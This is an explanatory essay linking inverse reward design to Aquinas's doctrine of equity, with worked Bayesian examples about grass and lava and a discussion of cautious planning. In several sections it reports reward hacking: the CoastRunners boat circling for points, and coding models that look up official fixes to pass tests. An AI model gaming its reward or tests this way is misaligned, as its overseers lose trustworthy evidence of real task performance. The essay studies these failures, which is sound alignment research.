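# Inverse reward design and equity: inferring what a designer or lawgiver intended in cases neither foresaw

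## Rules written for usual cases, in law and in machine learning

Inverse reward design is a machine learning method for inferring what a system's designer wanted from the goal the designer wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a guard against goals that work well in the situations the designer had in mind and badly elsewhere. Equity is a much older idea from moral and legal philosophy. In the sense used here, it is the virtue of setting aside the wording of a law in an unusual case where following it would do harm. Aristotle counted it among the virtues, calling it *epieikeia*, and Thomas Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae*, a thirteenth-century theology textbook, worked out when and why a person may act on it.

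Inverse reward design and equity both deal with cases where a person or a machine has to apply a rule to a situation the rule's writer never considered. Following the words may then defeat the writer's purpose, but an agent that drops the words whenever they look inconvenient is hardly following a rule.

### Reward functions and the boat that never finished

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting and receiving numbers in return. Researchers call the program an agent, and they usually describe its world as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states S (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted in the present one, a reward function r, and a horizon H, which is the number of steps before the run ends. The reward function attaches a number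 to each state. A policy is a complete plan of behaviour: for every state and every step, it gives the probability of each action. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward,

E[ r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H) ],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. Training is a search for a policy that comes close to this maximum.

Nothing outside that sum counts, so a state with no reward is worth reaching only as a way to states that have some, however much the people running the program care about it. The mathematics determines which behaviour is best for a given reward function but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, not where the reward function comes from. A person has to supply it and may get it wrong. It therefore helps to distinguish two reward functions. The specified reward, which the technical papers call the proxy reward, is the one the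 designer wrote down. The intended reward, or "true" reward in the papers, is the one that would express what the designer wanted in every situation. Usually nobody has written the intended reward down, because a designer who could write it would have used it.

The best-known illustration of the gap is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The OpenAI researchers training agents on the game assumed that the score would track the informal goal of finishing, and they added the game to an internal set of tests for racing programs with the score as the reward.

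The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, and its score was higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

Further training would not have helped, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the whole course holds 60 targets worth a point each, and a circuit of the lagoon takes ten seconds and yields three points. A boat that races properly collects 60 points and is done, while one that circles collects 18 points a minute and has the higher score after three minutes and twenty seconds. If the run lasts long enough, circling is the best policy under the specified reward, and a better learning algorithm would only find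 it sooner.

DeepMind (2020) analysed the case as one of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best, unless the designer derives the small rewards from a "potential", a number attached to each state, rewarding the agent for every rise in that number and penalising it for every fall. If the potential were distance covered towards the finish, a boat that completed a circle would receive no net reward from shaping. This method corrects the small rewards, but the designer still has to specify the goal.

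OpenAI suggested that the agent might copy human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or that people might rate its attempts as it learned. It might also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for this one, since racing games usually have finishing as their aim. Clark and Amodei thought this last approach was closer to how a person would play. But an inference from usual cases, like a written rule, can fail in an unusual one. They saw that an agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same penalty in a setting where leaving the road is a disaster.

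The pattern seen in the 2016 game also appears in far more capable systems. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave hard programming problems to leading coding models, a class of system rewarded in training for passing tests. Nearly all of them tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, for instance by searching a project's history for the official fix. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models in small text-based test worlds scored high on the stated reward but failed a hidden safety objective. The models had received no training on those tasks.

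Unlike the legal cases below, these rules failed in the setting they were chosen for. The CoastRunners score, for example, failed in the game for which OpenAI had adopted it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class the boat's behavior as "reward hacking" and distinguish it from a "negative side effect", where the designer leaves something important out. Their oldest example of a side effect is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and did not think of his food or his family. His case is much closer than the boat's to the problem that occupied Aquinas, because the wish worked as he meant it for cups and tables and failed only in cases he had not considered.

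### What a law is, and why it fails in some cases

In the question that opens the *Selections from Summa Theologica*, Aquinas defines law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made by whoever has care of the community, and promulgated. He argues for each of the four parts in turn. Law belongs to reason because it is a rule and measure of acts, which leads people to do something or holds them back from it, and directing acts to an end is the work of reason. An objector cites the Roman maxim that whatever pleases the sovereign has the force of law. Aquinas accepts the maxim only where the sovereign's will agrees with reason, since otherwise, he says, it would amount to lawlessness. Next he argues that every law has the common good as its end. Only the whole people, or a public person who has care of them, can make law, so the orders of the head of a household are not laws in the proper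 sense. Finally, a rule binds people only when someone applies it to them by making it known.

The common good is the shared welfare of a community, as opposed to the advantage of one member or group. Aquinas describes it as the happiness of the political community, of which each person and household is a part. A law can still deal with a small matter, since he says that particular commands also serve the common good as an end that everyone shares. For example, an order to keep a single gate shut can serve the common good if it makes the city safer.

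Aquinas explains why such an ordinance can fail when he asks whether a person subject to a law may act against what its words require. A lawgiver cannot foresee every individual case, so he writes for what happens most of the time while aiming at the common advantage. Aquinas gives the underlying reason in his later question on *Epieikeia*. Laws govern human acts, which are particular events that can vary in infinitely many ways, so no rule could hold good in every case.

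Aquinas also argues that even a lawgiver who could take every case into account should not write them all down, because the result would be confusing. He should instead make a law that suits the usual cases. This argument applies only partly to machines. A program can apply ten thousand exceptions without confusion, but the engineers who have to write and check them may get confused. The argument that a lawgiver cannot foresee every case applies fully, since engineers are no better able to foresee situations that nobody has thought of.

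### The sword and the gate

The first of Aquinas's two examples concerns deposits. The law requires people to return what others have left in their keeping, and in most cases this is just, since the thing belongs to the person who asks for it. But a madman might deposit his sword and later demand it back in a fury. The letter of the law requires the keeper to return it. In his question on *Epieikeia*, Aquinas says the keeper should refuse, because handing over the sword would be harmful. The same holds if a man in his right mind wants his deposit back in order to fight against his own country.

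In the other story, a city under siege has a law that its gates must stay closed, and most of the time this protects everyone inside. But some of the citizens the city depends on for its defence are outside the walls, pursued by the enemy, and the city will lose them if the gates stay shut. Aquinas concludes that the gates should be opened, against the letter of the law, to protect the common welfare as the lawgiver intended.

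The stories differ slightly in where the reason for breaking the rule comes from. The rule about the gate exists to keep the city safe, and the city's safety is also the reason to break it, so a guard who knew only the rule's purpose could work out what to do. The law on deposits presumably exists so that people have what is theirs, and that purpose alone supports giving the madman his sword. To justify refusing, the keeper has to consider something else, such as the danger to people nearby.

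The gate example was already old when Aquinas used it. In *De Inventione*, a Roman handbook of rhetoric from the first century BC, Cicero describes a man who illegally opened the gates at night during a war to let in reinforcements whom the enemy would otherwise have overwhelmed outside the walls. Cicero gives advocates arguments for both sides. The man's defender can say that the lawmaker, if he were alive, would approve and would have done the same. He can add that no household could run if everyone followed the exact words of an order and ignored what the person giving it meant.

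The advocate for the letter has good arguments too. The lawgiver could express himself, and lawmakers often write exceptions into laws, so the absence of one is evidence that he wanted none. Someone who infers his intention from his own words gets closer to it than someone who follows private suspicions. And if judges begin to accept reasons for breaking a law, citizens will no longer know what they must do. Aquinas answers the first argument by denying that anyone is wise enough to put into words everything that fits the end he has in mind. The worry about private suspicions is harder to dismiss. He meets it partly by restricting who may depart from the letter and when, with a separate rule for doubtful cases.

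### Epikeia and gnome

Epikeia, the usual English spelling of the Greek word, is the virtue of setting aside the letter of a law where following it would defeat justice and the common good. The question on *Epieikeia* gives its Latin name as *aequitas*, fairness. Aquinas treats it as a kind of justice, better than the kind that only observes the letter, and calls it "a higher rule of human acts". In his account, a person who acts from epikeia still does what is just, and sets aside only what is just as the law has fixed it. Strictness is right wherever the law ought to hold, but clinging to the letter where it ought not is a vice. Most usefully for the comparison with machines, epikeia involves judging a particular case rather than the law itself. Someone can say that the letter should not apply to this sword today and leave the law standing for all other cases. Saying that a law is badly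 made is a judgement on the law, so equity does not cover the CoastRunners score, which was a poor rule for the game from the start.

The Greek word gnome names the virtue of judging well in cases that the ordinary rules do not cover. In the article *Whether gnome (judging well according to general law) is a special virtue?*, Aquinas contrasts it with *synesis*, which is good judgement by the common rules of action. A person with synesis knows that deposits go back to their owners and applies this rule correctly. When an enemy of the country asks for his deposit, the common rules give the wrong answer, and someone must judge by higher principles. Aquinas compares this to explaining abnormal births in animals. In the biology of his time, a person who considered only the generative power of the seed could not judge such births with certainty, though a higher cause would account for them. He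 holds that only divine providence grasps everything that can happen outside the common course, though the most discerning people can judge more of it than others can. Gnome is thus the judgement by which a person sees that the letter of the law has failed and what to do instead, while epikeia is acting justly in such cases.

In outline, the designer of a machine learning system corresponds to the lawgiver, and the specified reward to the letter of the law. The training environment, made up of the situations the designer had in mind or tested, corresponds to what happens in most cases. A machine that maximises the specified reward as written in every situation resembles the keeper who hands the madman his sword. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their method to the way a listener works out what a speaker means, and do not draw the parallel with law. But their central proposal, that a machine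 should take the specified reward as evidence about the intended reward and not as its definition, sounds much like Aquinas on words and intentions. Does a machine that infers what its designer meant do what the equitable person does?

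## How inverse reward design infers what the designer meant

People usually write reward functions by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the machine's behaviour looks right in the situations they test. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong, using a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward penalises only the price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a stop when she would rather have the $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program switches to the nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one during testing, so it next buys a cheap overnight ticket.

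Suppose a friend knows which reward Alice chose and which flights she tested it on. He can tell that the nonstop flight was the best on that list for her, but not what she thinks of overnight flights, and he has no reason to take her silence for indifference. Inverse reward design expresses this reasoning as a formula.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the reward design problem, which they take from the computer scientist Satinder Singh and his co-authors. It has four parts: the intended reward, a model of the training environment (a Markov decision process with the reward left out), the set of rewards the designer could write, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each course of behaviour under a given reward. The designer has to pick a reward that makes the agent behave well as judged by the intended reward. Singh was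 interested in machines that plan badly, which can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's real aim. In their 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focus instead on a designer who has limited abilities and makes mistakes.

Inverse reward design infers the intended reward from the specified one, which requires an assumption about how designers choose rewards. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as measured by the intended reward. How the reward would perform in other environments does not affect her choice, because she was not thinking about them.

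To make this exact, the paper describes behaviour by features, which are quantities such as the number of steps taken or the number of steps on grass. A reward function is then a list of weights, one for each feature, and the value of a run is the total of each feature's count times its weight. Write v for the weights the designer specified and w for a candidate for the weights she intended. Let φ(v) stand for the average feature counts of an agent that pursues v in the training environment. If w is what she intended, the true value of that agent's behaviour is w·φ(v), and the probability that she writes v is

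P(v | w) = exp( β w·φ(v) ) / Z(w).

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x, and β (beta) measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w), the normalising constant, is the sum of exp( β w·φ(v′) ) over every reward v′ she might have written. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If one reward leads to behaviour worth one unit more than another, she is e^β times as likely to write it.

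Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) P(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone has seen the specified reward, and P(w | v) is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a program computes the right-hand side for every candidate and scales the results to sum to one.

The specified weights affect this calculation only through φ(v), the behaviour they cause in training. Alice could have given stopovers a weight of −5 or −50, and the inference would be the same as long as the program bought the same ticket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the specified reward "merely a statement about what behavior is good in the training environment".

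### An example with grass and lava

The running example in the 2017 paper is a robot that travels to a target over dirt and grass and later meets lava, which its designer had not thought of. A simplified version can be worked by hand. The training map has two routes to the target. Route D is six steps long and has no grass, while route G is four steps long and all grass. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Either the designer minds about grass, in which case each grassy step subtracts a further 1, or she does not care about it. The prior gives these two possibilities even odds. She can write a reward that sends the robot along D or one that sends it along G, and she writes the one for D. Beta is 1.

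| If the designer intends that | Value of D | Value of G | Probability that she picks the reward for D | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass costs 1 per step | −0.6 | −4.4 | 0.978 | 50% | 68% |
| grass costs nothing | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.450 | 50% | 32% |

If grass is bad, D is better by 3.8, and the designer picks the reward that leads to it 97.8% of the time. If grass is harmless, D is worse by only 0.2, so she still picks that reward by mistake 45% of the time. The new probability that grass is bad is therefore 0.978 / (0.978 + 0.450), or about 68%.

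D has the same value in both rows because it has no grass on it, so looking only at the route the designer chose would teach us nothing about grass. All the information comes from G, the route she turned down, which enters the calculation through Z(w). If she had written the reward for G instead, the probability that grass is bad would have fallen from 50% to about 4%.

The list of features could also include lava. Neither training route crosses any, so whatever weight a candidate reward gives to lava is multiplied by zero. The designer is therefore exactly as likely to write her reward if lava is deadly as if it is harmless, and a prior probability of 10% that lava is dangerous stays at 10%. A literal agent finds no penalty for lava in the specified reward and drives across it as if it were harmless. Inverse reward design remains uncertain about lava, which gives a cautious planner a reason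 to go round.

This result depends on a prior that treats grass and lava as unrelated. If the prior instead assumed that people who dislike one kind of rough ground tend to dislike the others, evidence about grass would also provide some evidence about lava.

### What beta means

When β is 0, the designer picks at random, so her choice is not evidence of what she wants and the posterior equals the prior. As β rises, she makes fewer mistakes and her choice is stronger evidence. In the example, the probability that grass is bad rises from 50% to 55% if β is 0.1, 68% if it is 1, 89% if it is 10 and 98% if it is 20.

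Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that when β is extremely high, the choice becomes a set of hard constraints under which the chosen behaviour must be at least as good as every alternative according to the intended reward. This rules out the candidate with no penalty for grass. They also give a reason for using an exponential. If all we know about a person is how far her choices fall short of the best on average, the distribution that assumes nothing more has the exponential form, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

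### Two ways round the normalising constant

Z(w) has only two terms in the example, but a reward with ten features and ten possible weights for each has ten billion versions. For each version, the program has to solve a planning problem to work out how an agent would behave in the training environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) note in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that distributions with this double difficulty are called "doubly intractable". The program still needs Z(w), because everything it can learn in the example comes from Z(w). Z(w) also keeps the inference from favouring candidates that give a high value to every course of behaviour.

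Mindermann and colleagues avoid some of the computation by planning once for each possible reward and storing the resulting behaviour. They can reuse it because it does not depend on which candidate w they are testing. They can then normalise the posterior by summing over candidates, without further planning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a limited random sample of rewards and solves the training environment for each. They found that including the candidate itself in the sample helped.

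The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories, the possible courses of behaviour in the training environment, written ξ:

P(w | v) ∝ [ exp( w·φ(v) ) / Σ exp( w·φ(ξ) ) ]^β P(w).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a noisy expert who wanted w would behave in the way that v brings about. Raising it to the power β is like assuming that the program has watched the expert do so β times, and β is larger the better the designer is assumed to be. So the program works out what an agent pursuing the specified reward would do in training, treats the result as β demonstrations by the designer, and applies the standard methods for learning from demonstrations.

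On the grass map, the two formulas agree when β is 1, but at higher β the approximation gives a higher probability that grass is bad. When β is 2, the probability is 71% under the exact formula and 83% under the approximation. When β is 5, the figures are 79% and 98%. In the exact formula, a higher β means that the designer made a single choice more carefully, and even a fairly careful designer may pick the slightly longer route if grass is harmless. The approximation instead treats a higher β as several independent choices of that route, and a designer is much less likely to make the same mistake several times than once.

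A designer sometimes provides several independent choices. Ratner and colleagues asked people to write a separate reward for each training environment, multiplied the probabilities together, and inferred one common reward. Two copies of the grass map with β at 1 would give 83% again. In one of their studies, 30 people used sliders to set the weights of a reward for five small maps, trying to reproduce a route they had seen. Across this study and another with a robot arm, people took 51% less time on average when they designed for one environment at a time than when they designed a single reward for all of them. The results also had 70% less regret in new environments, where regret is the value lost compared with the best possible behaviour. This is evidence that the inference can work on rewards written by real people, which the 2017 experiments could not provide because they had no human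 designers. However, everyone in these studies knew exactly what behaviour they were aiming for.

### Learning from demonstrations, and from what people say

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the related problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches an expert act and infers the reward that the expert's behaviour serves. In inverse reward design, the machine sees a written reward instead. Jeon and colleagues show how close the two problems are by treating both as choices from a set of options, with a rule that translates each option into behaviour by the machine. A person who gives a demonstration chooses among all possible trajectories, which are already behaviour and need no translation. When a person writes a reward, the options are all the rewards she could write, and each is translated into the behaviour it would cause. The same exponential formula covers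 both kinds of choice, as well as others such as switching a robot off rather than letting it carry on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. A written reward is more practical when the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it herself. But she has to think in weights and features to write one, and may never look closely at what they imply.

They also compare their method with pragmatics, the study of how people understand more from an utterance than its words literally mean. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, even though the sentence would still be true if all of them were red. Recent models of this reasoning begin with an imagined literal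 listener, who takes words at face value. The speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers from those words what the speaker wanted. In inverse reward design, the literal agent takes the place of the literal listener, and the designer takes the place of the speaker.

Cicero gave advocates for the letter of the law the argument that a lawmaker who wrote no exception wanted none. By the formula, this inference is sound when the exception would have made a difference in the cases the lawmaker had in mind. A designer who could see the grassy route and wrote no penalty for grass probably did not mind grass. The same inference fails for lava, because a lava penalty would have changed nothing on her map.

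Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, apply the idea to ordinary speech. They imagine an expert teaching someone to forage for mushrooms. The expert knows the first patch but not the later ones, and can give an instruction ("pick that one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"). In their simulations, speakers who cared mainly about the current patch tended to give instructions, or exaggerated descriptions that led to the right choice in that patch. Speakers who looked further ahead gave accurate descriptions. A listener who knows how far ahead the speaker is looking can use inverse reward design to learn more from the same words than by taking them literally.

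### What the inference takes for granted

The intended reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates, because no evidence can raise the probability of a reward that the prior leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a program that describes terrain by red, green and blue colour values; probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer cares about. The grass example has the same weakness. Suppose the designer avoids route G because it runs past a neighbour's window. The program has only two hypotheses, both about grass, so it infers that grass is probably bad and will still take a paved path past the window. Richer sets of candidates help. Mindermann and colleagues used designers' answers about simple weighted sums to infer intended rewards with hundreds of interactions between features, but for anything absent from training, the posterior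 is still no better than the chosen prior.

The program must also use the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose she never thought about lava, but the program wrongly assumes that her training map offered a shortcut across it, as long as route G and with the same possible penalties. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so it would have sent the robot across. The program would then infer that she accepted the crossing, and the probability that lava is dangerous would fall from 50% to about 4%.

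Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake for demonstrations in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, and noted that it can also occur with written rewards. In their illustration, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger one on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst of their simulated cases, the inference moved strongly towards the opposite of the truth, but the damage varied widely between cases. They proved that the errors cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either set of options and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

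In the mushroom simulations, a listener who overestimated how far ahead the speaker was thinking did worse than one who took her words literally. Sumers and colleagues then had the listener infer the speaker's horizon along with the reward, which made the conclusions more cautious and removed most of this risk. A designer of machines can make her intent easier to infer by keeping a record of her tests, but lawgivers seldom leave a list of the cases they had in mind.

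The inference also depends on the model of the designer's mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can work out β from a person's choices without a known reward to calibrate against. β appears in the formula only multiplied by w, so a careless designer with strong preferences makes the same choices as a careful one with weak preferences. If β has to be a guess, it is better to guess low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when the person has chosen badly, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. When she has chosen perfectly, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation at any β. On the grass map, if the designer does not mind grass and wrote the reward for D by mistake, a β of 1 gives the truth a probability of 32%, while a β of 20 gives it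 2%.

All of this assumes that mistakes are random and that more serious ones are rarer, but people also make systematic mistakes. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off, and a program that models her errors as purely random infers that she places little value on the better one. Using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. A designer who watches only the first minute of a test run would mislead the method in a similar way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic errors for later work.

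Mistakes about the setting can be just as serious. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the standard models of behaviour are robust to some errors and very sensitive to others. Being slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

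### Why more evidence may not settle it

The assumption about the designer can't be replaced with a model learned from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Even someone who could predict a person's every action could therefore attribute any reward to her.

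Scientists often get out of such difficulties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together, and on this measure some absurd explanations do very well. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. Another is that she wants exactly to perform each action she performs, and is therefore perfectly rational. Both are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account has to record how strong each human bias is and where it operates, which takes a great deal more. (They argue for this last step and do not prove it.)

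Worse, every sensible account has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always chooses as badly as possible. The formula of inverse reward design has one too, because reversing the sign of β and of every weight in w leaves their product, and therefore every probability, unchanged. On the grass map, a designer with a β of −1 who writes the reward for D probably doesn't mind grass. Only the decision to make β positive excludes her, which amounts to assuming that designers try to get what they want.

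Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, and compare their result to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and so must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The result does not refute inverse reward design, which openly assumes a model of the designer and does not try to learn one, but it does mean that collecting more rewards from the same designer cannot confirm the model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes getting outside evidence by observing people on tasks where the reward is already known and learning how their behaviour relates to it. Ratner and colleagues produced this kind of data in their study, in which the experimenters knew the right answer.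 The approach relies on people treating tasks with known goals much as they treat their own tasks.

Even with a correct model, behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential of the kind used in reward shaping. Adding such a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so nobody can detect it by watching the policy. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless while the machine stays in the environment where it learned the reward. They also show that there is no such guarantee in new environments, which inverse reward design is meant to handle.

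Varied training environments help to some extent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, what the machine learns will carry over to other environments, even if the exact reward remains unknown. In the grass example, though, adding any number of lava-free maps would not change the probability that lava is dangerous.

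The designer's mistakes can also help, because mistakes that follow a known pattern show how she ranks the actions below her first choice, which flawless behavior would not reveal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out how to get what she wants, as designers who work by trial and error often are. If an observer can assume only that her average shortfall approaches zero over time, he can learn at most which action is best. If he can assume that she keeps making mistakes, and that worse mistakes are exponentially rarer, as β describes, he can recover how much better one action is than another, up to a fixed total.

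Some recent work accepts that several rewards will remain possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) classes inverse reward design among attempts to correct the specified reward, and instead trains the machine against a range of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use no prior. They keep every reward that fits the evidence, work out the most each decision could lose under any of those rewards, and choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. This smallest loss measures how far the evidence falls short for the task. It can be small even when the reward is very uncertain, if the remaining rewards mostly lead to the same decision. If it is too large, the options they see are to collect more evidence or accept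 a weaker guarantee.

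## How uncertainty about the reward becomes caution, and what the experiments found

Inverse reward design gives a robot a list of possible rewards and a probability for each. Any caution in the robot's behavior comes from the planner, the part of the program that chooses a route, and not from this inference. Two robots with the same probabilities can therefore behave in opposite ways on the same map.

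### The same probabilities, two different routes

Suppose the robot from the grass example comes to a new map with two routes to its target. Route L takes three steps, one of them on lava. Route S takes seven steps, with no lava or grass. Each step still subtracts 0.1. The designer's reward provides no evidence about lava, so the robot has to rely on its prior, which in this example gives equal probability to three values for a step on lava: −10 (it destroys the robot), 0 (it is harmless) and +10 (it is treasure).

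| Value of the step on lava | Route L | Route S |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.3 | −0.7 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| +10 | 9.7 | −0.7 |
| Average of the three | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Worst of the three | −10.3 | −0.7 |

If a planner maximises its average reward across the reward functions that remain plausible, it drives across the lava. A worst-case planner goes round the lava because it chooses the action with the highest value under the least favourable of those functions.

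Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the inferred uncertainty. Planning for the average of many rewards is the same as planning for a single reward with the average weights. Here the average weight on lava is 0, the same as a literal agent's, so the averaging agent and the literal agent behave identically.

An averaging planner would still avoid the lava and take route S if its prior put the average value of the lava step below −0.4, for instance by giving −10 a probability of 10% and 0 the other 90%. But then someone has built in the belief that unfamiliar ground is more often bad than good. A worst-case planner avoids the lava as long as −10 is among the candidate values it considers.

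The cautious robot loses 0.4 in reward by going the long way if the lava was harmless, and 10.4 if it was treasure.

A program can rarely check every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample from the posterior and plan for the worst reward in the sample. In practice, then, a reward counts as "plausible" only if it is probable enough to turn up in the sample. If one candidate in three makes lava deadly, ten draws will miss it less than 2% of the time. If only one in a hundred does, ten draws will miss it 90% of the time and a hundred draws 37% of the time.

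The program can look for the worst case in two ways. It can take one reward for the whole route and choose the route ξ that maximises

min over w of w·φ(ξ),

where w runs over the sampled rewards and φ(ξ) is the route's feature counts. Or it can take the worst reward separately at each step and choose the route that maximises

Σ min over w of w·φ(s),

where the sum runs over the states s along the route.

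The second way is more pessimistic. Suppose a three-step route has one step on lava and one on ice, and there are only two candidate rewards: either lava is worth −10 and ice +10, or the reverse. If the robot evaluates the route as a whole, lava and ice cancel under both candidates, so the route is worth −0.3 and beats route S. If it evaluates each step separately, it counts both lava and ice as −10, though neither candidate does, so the total is −20.3 and the robot takes route S.

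Even so, the step-by-step version did much better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling was the reason. A worst case for a whole route requires one sampled reward that is pessimistic about every kind of ground at once, while the step-by-step version can use a different sample for each kind. The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because each state gets a single pessimistic value and ordinary planning methods apply.

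### What counts as zero

Worst-case planning, unlike averaging, has the drawback that its choice can depend on which outcome counts as zero. Suppose the program subtracts route L's feature counts from those of every route, so that crossing the lava is worth 0 whatever the reward. Route S is then worth 9.6 if lava is deadly, −0.4 if it is harmless and −10.4 if it is treasure. L is still better by 0.4 on average. But the worst case for S is now −10.4, for missing the treasure, and the worst case for L is 0, so the cautious planner drives into the lava, even though nothing about the lava has changed.

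A feature's zero point usually depends on how someone happened to encode it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the program must compare rewards with a deliberately chosen reference point. They tried three reference points, which the table applies to the two routes and, for comparison, the lava crossing.

| What counts as zero | Worst case for L | Worst case for S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
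| Staying at the start | −10.3 | −0.7 | S |
| Behaviour in training (route D, six steps) | −9.7 | −0.1 | S |
| The routes available on the new map | −9.6 | −10.4 | L |
| Crossing the lava | 0 | −10.4 | L |

If the starting position is assigned a reward of zero, a robot that is very uncertain about its rewards will try to stay where it is. That is safe on a grid, but not for a car in moving traffic.

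When training behaviour is the zero point for reward, the robot defaults to the behaviour closest to what the specified reward would have produced in training. In legal terms, this is a presumption in favour of acting as in the usual case.

The remaining option subtracts, for each candidate reward w, the quantity log Σ exp( w·φ(ξ) ), summed over all available routes. The result is the logarithm of the probability that a noisy expert who wanted w would take the route. This favours routes that compare fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate, and it is close to minimising the largest possible regret. In the example it sends the robot across the lava, because missing treasure would be slightly worse (10.4) than making a deadly crossing (9.6).

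Training behaviour was the reference point that did best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their test maps being similar to their training maps, so the robot could usually find a route much like one it could have taken in training. They expect the right reference point to vary with the situation. The posterior does not determine it, so somebody has to choose the safe default, and the example shows that this choice alone can reverse what a cautious machine does.

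### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the inference together with worst-case planning in a grid world called Lavaland. A robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The intended reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with a literal agent's.

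In the simplest of the four conditions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of ground, including lava, and the specified reward was based on training maps where the lava indicator never came on.

Another condition imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. An agent that takes its reward literally may head straight for the lava if that reward relies on the first sensor. Inverse reward design treats rewards based on either sensor as equally likely, because both would have produced the same behaviour in training. Worst-case planning then sends the robot to a target that both sensors recognise. The authors compare this to a racing game in which points and winning go together until the agent finds a loophole. This case is easier than CoastRunners,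 where points and winning diverged during training.

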